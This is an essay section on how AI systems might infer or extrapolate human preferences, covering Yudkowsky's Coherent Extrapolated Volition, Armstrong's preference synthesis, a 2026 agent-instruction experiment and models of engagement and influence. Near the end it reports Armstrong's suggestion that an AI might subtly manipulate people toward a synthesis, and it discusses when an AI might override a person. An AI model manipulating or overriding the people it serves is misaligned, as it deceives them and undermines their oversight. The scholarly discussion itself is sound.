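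The theorem shows that we can't choose a description from observation alone, but not that every assumption is equally good. Wanting something ordinarily means tending to pursue it with some success, while still being able to fail. If Martin valued whatever he did, he could never fail. If he always chose the worst option, he would never succeed except by accident. If he acted purely by habit, he would want nothing. Our ordinary idea of wanting therefore rules out all three descriptions before we look at his behaviour, without assuming anything about cake.

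It is harder to choose between descriptions that a friend of his might believe. Perhaps Martin loves cake, thinks it worth the harm to his health, and makes his morning promises because his wife is listening. We could check whether he also makes them when he is alone, or whether he would pay for a lock on the cupboard. If he did both, most of us would conclude that he really wants to stop, because we assume that people usually try to get what they want. This assumption is modest, and we rely on it whenever we interpret what someone does.

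But two friends might agree about all of this and still disagree about whether Martin's love of cake is one of his values or an obstacle to them. Frankfurt would ask which desire Martin wants to act on, Watson would ask what he judges worthwhile, and Heathwood would ask what genuinely attracts him. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, and the comparison fits this disagreement best. Whether Martin is trying to give up cake seems to be a fact about his psychology, but psychology alone doesn't determine which of his desires a helper should serve.

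### Telling an AI agent or showing it

People increasingly have to communicate their preferences to AI systems that act for them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares describing one's preferences in words with letting an AI system see one's choices. The researchers ran experimental sessions in February, March and April 2026 and analysed data from 267 American adults. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could then see these choices while writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers paid bonuses based partly on the agents' choices, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

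The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to set up separate agents for each participant, and tested how well the agents predicted the new choices.

| Information the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

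The difference between 71 and 74 percent is statistically clear but small. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they weren't easy ones, such as choices where one lottery was obviously better. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75 percent, about as well as the agent that saw them. The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people have trouble doing so. The advantage of choices was greatest for people whose answers most often showed reversals like those in Allais's problem, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

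Results varied widely between people. Agents given a participant's choices did better for 46 percent of participants, agents given written instructions did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick which agent would act for them. Among those for whom the pick made a difference, 56 percent picked the better agent, which is not clearly better than guessing. The main results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4. But when an agent received both kinds of information and they conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent.

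The experiment scores agents by how well they predict what people later choose. This is reasonable for small lotteries, where few people are tempted by an option they have sworn off. For Martin, the agent that had seen what he does in the evenings would order cake and get a perfect score, while the agent that had read "I want to stop eating cake" would get almost everything wrong. Ellis and Huang recognise this and leave cases where stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because of present bias, to future research. The problem can also arise with lotteries. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected lottery choices that broke rules they had accepted, and an agent that predicted their original choices would have scored well by repeating their mistakes.

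### When more clicks mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the harder case, in which an online platform tries to make its users better off but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

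Each user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each post or video, there is a probability p that system 1 moves straight on to the next one before system 2 can decide. They call p the content's moreishness. System 2 still wants more with probability q after each item. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and each item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items bring it only the cost. The expected number of items, T, and the expected benefit to system 2, S, are:

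T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if S would be negative. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

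If a platform replaced its original content with better content, visits would grow from 5 items to 10. Making the original content much more moreish would produce the same growth, but the user would then gain nothing from visiting, and would suddenly quit if the platform went any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with no benefit. They prove the same for a case in which more moreish content is also more valuable, although in that case a little moreishness can make users better off.

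Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for the guest with the crisps, but someone's forward-looking side can be mistaken, as Huck's was. They also assume that system 2 decides whether to make each visit, so staying away is a sign of what the user endorses. But Ruth often opens her phone out of habit, so counting her visits might reveal as little about what she endorses as counting the posts she reads.

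## Fred's two boxes: extrapolating wants from a full brain record

A platform that counts Ruth's visits learns very little about her. Even with a complete record of her brain, including every belief, urge, memory and resolution, it would still need a way to work out what she would endorse. Yudkowsky (2004) suggests one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted to give a future AI, far more capable than people, a goal that would serve humankind as a whole, but he starts with how to help one person, an imaginary man called Fred.

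### A diamond in the other box

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B could tell him so, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. Yudkowsky thinks the helper would not be helping Fred by just giving him A. Fred's decision is A, but in a sense he also wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition.

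He describes in four ways what is wrong with giving Fred box A: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions agree here but could disagree in other cases. If the helper put a perfect glass copy of the diamond in box A, Fred might never feel disappointment or regret, but he still wouldn't have a diamond.

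A full record of Fred's brain would contain his desire for the diamond and his belief that it is in box A, but not the diamond's real location or anything labelled "volition". An AI would have to combine the record with what it knew about the boxes to work out what Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for doing this a "dynamic", and warns that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could imagine a potted plant in Fred's place and treat the waving of its leaves as his volition. The record describes Fred only as he is now, so the procedure has to determine which changes to imagine and whose verdict to accept. Even sorting the record into beliefs and desires requires assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player illustrated.

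### Knowing more, thinking faster and being better

Yudkowsky asks what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more is enough to make Fred choose box B. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, changes how people pursue their goals. Suppose Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would find and prefer a simple method using only three ropes and a teddy bear.

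Fred's other case is harder. He decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky then imagines looking inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth of the islands where he lives, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years even after he found that out. The history of his thoughts reveals that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the reason he gives is a rationalisation. If his hatred faded, he would reject the plan and be horrified by it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. (He would refuse to help with the murder anyway, on moral grounds. His question is only whether it would count as helping Fred.)

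| Change to Fred | Boxes | Steve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Asks for A | Decides to kill him |
| Knows more | Asks for B | May spare him, if he sees that he is acting from hatred |
| Thinks faster | No further change | May only plan the murder better |
| Is more the person he wishes to be | No further change | Spares him |

Knowing more might save Steve, because Fred would learn his real motive, which he thinks can't justify killing. But he might find another excuse, and only the last change deals with the hatred itself.

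The brain record can't settle whether to make that change, because it contains both Fred's hatred and his hope of being rid of it. A different procedure could strengthen the hatred, weaken the moral belief and produce a Fred who was glad to have killed Steve. Yudkowsky goes the other way because Fred himself would want that. Before working out what an improved Fred would choose, the AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire to count. This is close to Frankfurt's question about which desire a person wants to act on, and Watson's objection applies here too, since we can ask why Fred's hope should have more authority than his hatred. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that Fred would predictably regret the murder, just as he would regret choosing the empty box. Yudkowsky suspects we would treat the two cases alike if people could routinely alter their own characters.

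The full formula also includes growing up with other people. The AI would model a Fred who argues with others, makes friends and learns from them, because a Fred who made every decision in isolation would be a poor guide to how the real Fred would develop.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others, and Yudkowsky explains why with another banana example. We may be able to predict whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. But if the best prediction is a 30 percent chance that he will, his volition has *spread*. The uncertainty may come from unknown facts, calculations too hard to carry out, or randomness in physics.

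*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. Better prediction might reduce spread, but it wouldn't reduce muddle, because the AI can already predict how Fred would react either way.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The teddy-bear method is a short distance away, since Fred would readily accept it once someone showed him. Sparing Steve is a medium distance away. Fred might need long education and argument before he agreed, though it would seem obvious afterwards. A result at a long distance would make no sense to him.

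Imagining a better Fred can reduce or increase spread. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person. But if she is unsure what kind of person to become, hundreds of her other choices may be unpredictable too.

This matters most when the question is far from anything Fred has considered. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how to program one. Fred would need years of education first, and the different Freds who could emerge from it would write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

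### When to wait and when to warn

Fred's case suggests that it is often easier to predict what people would reject than what they would choose. Yudkowsky's safeguards reflect this. When the AI can't predict how people's wishes will develop, it should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If spread and muddle are severe, it should put the problem aside, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. An AI serving Sartre's student would try to keep him able to either go to England or stay at home while he decided.

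Yudkowsky also thinks that spread and distance should weaken instructions ("do this") much faster than warnings ("don't do that"). Suppose there is an 80 percent probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A warning rules out only a small part of the future, far less than an instruction to aim for one small part would.

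However, knowing what a person would regret does not always settle what to advise. Pettigrew's novelist, Cheragh, would regret writing her book because her standards would have risen, but she would also regret not writing it because her standards would have stayed the same. Her volition is muddled, as Fred's is about the banana. An AI that considered only the first regret would stop her from writing a book she had planned for five years.

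Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers. They should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept Fred's view of what he wants. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with young children. By this rule, a friend who stops Fred from killing Steve while Fred protests can't claim to be acting on Fred's behalf, though he can still act for Steve's sake.

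The rule does not carry over to an AI. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AI to a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred angrily orders it to. He doubts that granting the wish would help Fred, and sees little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing them with a bullet. But he doesn't say exactly when the AI should override a person who has understood the warning, and the accuracy of the extrapolation would matter most in that case.

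He offered all of this provisionally. He called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them. Before finishing the essay, he decided that his rules about how strongly extrapolated wishes should influence the world might not belong in the AI's initial procedure. He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

He kept the idea of extrapolated volition but later divided it in two. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents it as a theory of what people mean when they ask what is right. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a goal that a project might give its second AI, after building one for more limited tasks.

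Yudkowsky also described the basic method more concretely in a comment on a post by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013). An AI with an accurate model of a man would predict that he will drink a glass of bleach he thinks is water. If the AI could separate his goals from his beliefs, it could replace his beliefs with its own and run the model again, which would now predict that he chooses water. But Yudkowsky warned that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it would take more than correcting a few beliefs.

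### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong's 2019 plan starts from that mess. He and Mindermann had shown that no one can infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, so he had to make an assumption about where preferences are. He located them in the small mental models that people use to compare outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the plan, gives the example of someone who is going to a film and would prefer to bring a friend. Her mental model includes the film, herself and whether the friend comes, and leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. She might lie about it, but he thinks that people who knowingly lie are saying something different from what they model in their heads.

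An AI would collect these preferences from what a person thinks and from how she would respond to short hypothetical questions, since long ones could give her preferences she didn't have before. The AI would estimate how strong each preference is, extend it to similar situations and put it on a common scale with the others. It would then use her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, to raise or lower the weights of the rest, and combine everything into a utility function. Along the way, it would correct preferences that depend on false beliefs. If Lonnie wants milk only because he wrongly expects it to make him feel better, the AI would drop his desire for milk and keep his desire to feel better.

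Suppose Ruth can spend Thursday evenings either working overtime or singing in a choir. Her desire for money has a weight of 6 and her desire to sing has a weight of 4. She also wants to care half as much about money. But she is tired of trying to improve herself, and wants all such wishes to have only half their usual effect. If the AI halves the effect of these wishes first, her wish to care less about money reduces the weight of her desire for money by a quarter instead of a half.

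| Meta-preferences applied | Money | Singing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Overtime |
| Care less about money | 3 | 4 | Choir |
| Improve herself less, then care less about money | 4.5 | 4 | Overtime |
| Care less about money, then improve herself less | 3 | 4 | Choir |

In the last row, the AI has already halved the weight of money, so the other meta-preference has nothing left to weaken. Armstrong's plan follows the third row, because he sorts meta-preferences into levels and lets the higher ones adjust the lower ones. This settles the order for Ruth, but he acknowledges that preferences about their own weight, or about each other's, are harder to handle. The result also depends on how strong the meta-preferences are. If Ruth were not tired of self-improvement, a wish to care 30 percent less about money would leave her working overtime, which would still outweigh the choir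 by 4.2 to 4, while a wish to care 40 percent less would send her to the choir.

The answer can also depend on how the AI combines the preferences. By default, Armstrong adds together preferences about the world, such as a wish for the economy to grow. He thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Ruth, for example, might want to be both a reliable sister and an adventurous person. One plan for her summer scores 10 for reliability and 0 for adventure, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 10 to 8, but judging each plan by its lower score favours the second by 4 to 0.

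These defaults ensure that the process reaches a result even if the person has no strong views about how to settle her conflicts, though strong meta-preferences can override the defaults. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects less consistent preferences to drift in directions nobody controls, or to lead people to lose things they value for nothing. Yudkowsky's AI would stop if a person's wishes were too chaotic, but Armstrong's is supposed to produce an answer. For someone like Sartre's student, that answer might come mostly from the defaults. Armstrong considers gaps in people's preferences harder to handle than contradictions. His example is an elected leader who starts to behave like a tyrant. People may never have considered whether to resist such a leader or wait for the next election, so they have no partial preference for the AI to find. He therefore advises against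 going so far from ordinary human life that our moral categories start to break down.

Armstrong deliberately does not aim for reflective equilibrium. He fears that a push for coherence would discard things people care about, because preferences fit together most easily when there are very few of them. He would rather have an inelegant result that preserves more preferences, though this also means keeping more of the bad ones. If Fred's hatred is intense and his hope of overcoming it is faint, the combined result could still favour killing Steve. Armstrong accepts that a bigoted or selfish person would have a bigoted or selfish synthesis. Yudkowsky gets a kinder Fred by following Fred's hope through years of imagined growth, whereas Armstrong uses the preferences Fred has at about the present time.

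### Which better self

Yudkowsky's result depends on Fred having a single clear wish about what to become. Suppose Fred also wants to be a man who never lets an enemy go unpunished. An AI could make him more like either ideal, but only one of the resulting Freds would spare Steve. The AI can't choose by asking which ideal a wiser Fred would prefer unless it already knows what counts as wiser.

Yudkowsky discusses this circle in reply to someone who suggested relying on the wisest people. He proposes asking what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, rather than if he were wiser. We could then imagine a Fred who was wiser by that definition, ask him for a better one, and repeat, keeping track of the growing distance. This removes the circularity, but the process still starts from the actual Fred. If more knowledge leaves him torn between mercy and vengeance,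 each ideal could lead to its own stable definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and leave Fred's options open. That seems reasonable, but it means the procedure offers no guidance to people who are divided about who to be.

The order of the changes matters here too. Huck wishes he were better at obeying his conscience. If an AI first made him more like the person he wished to be, he might turn Jim in. If it first taught him what slavery does to people, he might stop wishing to be that person. Yudkowsky knew that the order could matter, and would allow an AI to try a second order if the first gave no coherent answer. But for Huck, both orders might give coherent answers that conflict with each other.

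### Raw desires and refined ones

Scanning a brain for desires and then refining them also seems odd. People turn to scans because they don't trust what others say and do, and hope to find something more basic. But if the basic desires need so much correction before they count, it is unclear why they were a better place to start. Fred's considered statement that hatred never justifies killing is already closer to the final verdict than the hatred a scan would find.

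The two steps can be compatible if the scan provides evidence but has no special authority. Fred's record contains his moral beliefs and hopes as well as his hatred, and it reveals a motive he has hidden from himself. An interviewer who relied on his words would think he was trying to protect people. On this view, though, finding the hatred in a scan doesn't make it more real, or make the desires Fred has thought about and expressed count for less.

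It would still be hard to check the result. The two women with brain implants could tell their doctors whether the treatment was helping, but if Fred rejects his extrapolated volition, the AI may have made a mistake, or he may just not understand the result yet. Armstrong expects people to almost always reject a machine's account of what they really prefer, partly because they resent having it imposed on them. He suggests involving them in building the synthesis to make them more willing to accept it. He has also raised the possibility that, if we were confident the result was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards it. Their agreement would then be very weak evidence that the AI had got it right.

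### Finding out what someone values

Fred's imagined later self resembles the ideal adviser who told Lonnie to drink water, so the objections to such advisers might apply to him too. Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that the two serve different purposes. Ideal-adviser theories define what is good for a person, so they must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Extrapolating one person's volition is only meant to help an AI find out, with reasonable accuracy, what that person values, and it can be useful for that even if it is sometimes wrong.

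They don't think this distinction is enough on its own, and they find that four objections from Sobel could still cause trouble. A person's extrapolated selves may disagree, and an adviser who remembers many lives may be unable to compare them fairly. Living them all, and forgetting each before the next, might also drive him insane. He might also conclude, having known near-perfection, that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone with severe brain damage might despair of her life because she compared it with the one she had before.

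Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person that had developed in different ways from different starting times, and these versions would vote and trade with each other. A version of Ruth who had become a nun might give up her say over where Ruth lives in return for an hour of silence each morning. This lets the AI combine conflicting advice. It also avoids the problems with memory and sanity, because no single version has to live every life.

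The last objection still mostly applies, because every member of the parliament might be used to a much better life than Ruth's. Members would also have to judge lives they had never lived. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. Simulations detailed enough to vote might also be people whose interests matter in their own right.

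The appeal to approximation also requires that what Ruth values is already settled, so that the parliament can estimate it. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what settles it. Armstrong can't use this defence so easily, because he thinks an AI would construct a person's overall preferences, not discover them. Yudkowsky can't either when he presents extrapolated volition as a moral theory, because he then defines what is right as whatever the extrapolation produces. Disagreement among the extrapolated selves is then a problem for the definition again.

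### Approval from a later self

An AI could avoid imagining a future Ruth if it waited for the real one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, and that designers should therefore set limits on how they do so. One limit concerns what a person thinks afterwards:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens between Ruth and the system up to time T, including changes in her beliefs and desires. Her preferences at the end are θ_T, and D measures how dissatisfied she is at that point with how things went. D is high if she would prefer some change that could easily have been made. The system is acceptable only if D is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε. An app fails this test if, after a year of using it, Ruth wishes it had not taken up her evenings.

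But the app may have produced the preferences by which she judges it. If it gradually makes her love the feeds and forget why she wanted quiet evenings, she may be satisfied at the end of the year. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and cap both the gap at any one time and the total of the gaps.

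Suppose we rate Ruth's liking for the feeds at 3 out of 10, and it would stay there without the app. With the app, it rises to 4, 5 and 6 over three months, so the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the total is 6. A limit of 5 would rule the app out even if Ruth ended up happy with it. Now suppose the baseline is a rival app that would have raised her rating to 4, 4.5 and 5. The gaps are then 0, 0.5 and 1, and the total is 1.5, so the app passes. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's.

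A limit on the amount of influence also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The woman whose family kept her out of school might change a great deal after a year of evening classes and be grateful for it. A strict limit could rule out the classes while allowing an app to make her slightly more fond of gambling. Kanwal and Tran recognise that comparing people with how they would be if left alone works badly when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also propose that a system should not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would rule out an app that changed Ruth's tastes by deceiving her, but not one that did so by showing her things she enjoyed.

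The date of the final judgement also matters. Ruth may approve after three months and regret it after ten years, or the reverse. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed date for simplicity and mention that designers could require approval over a longer period. They have not tested any of this on people, and they leave open how to measure preferences or regret.

A person's wishes from before the influence began could also be a check, as they were for the women with the implants. But many people have no earlier wish to consult. A woman who has never imagined studying can't have wanted it beforehand, and if she is later glad she studied, the classes will be part of the reason.
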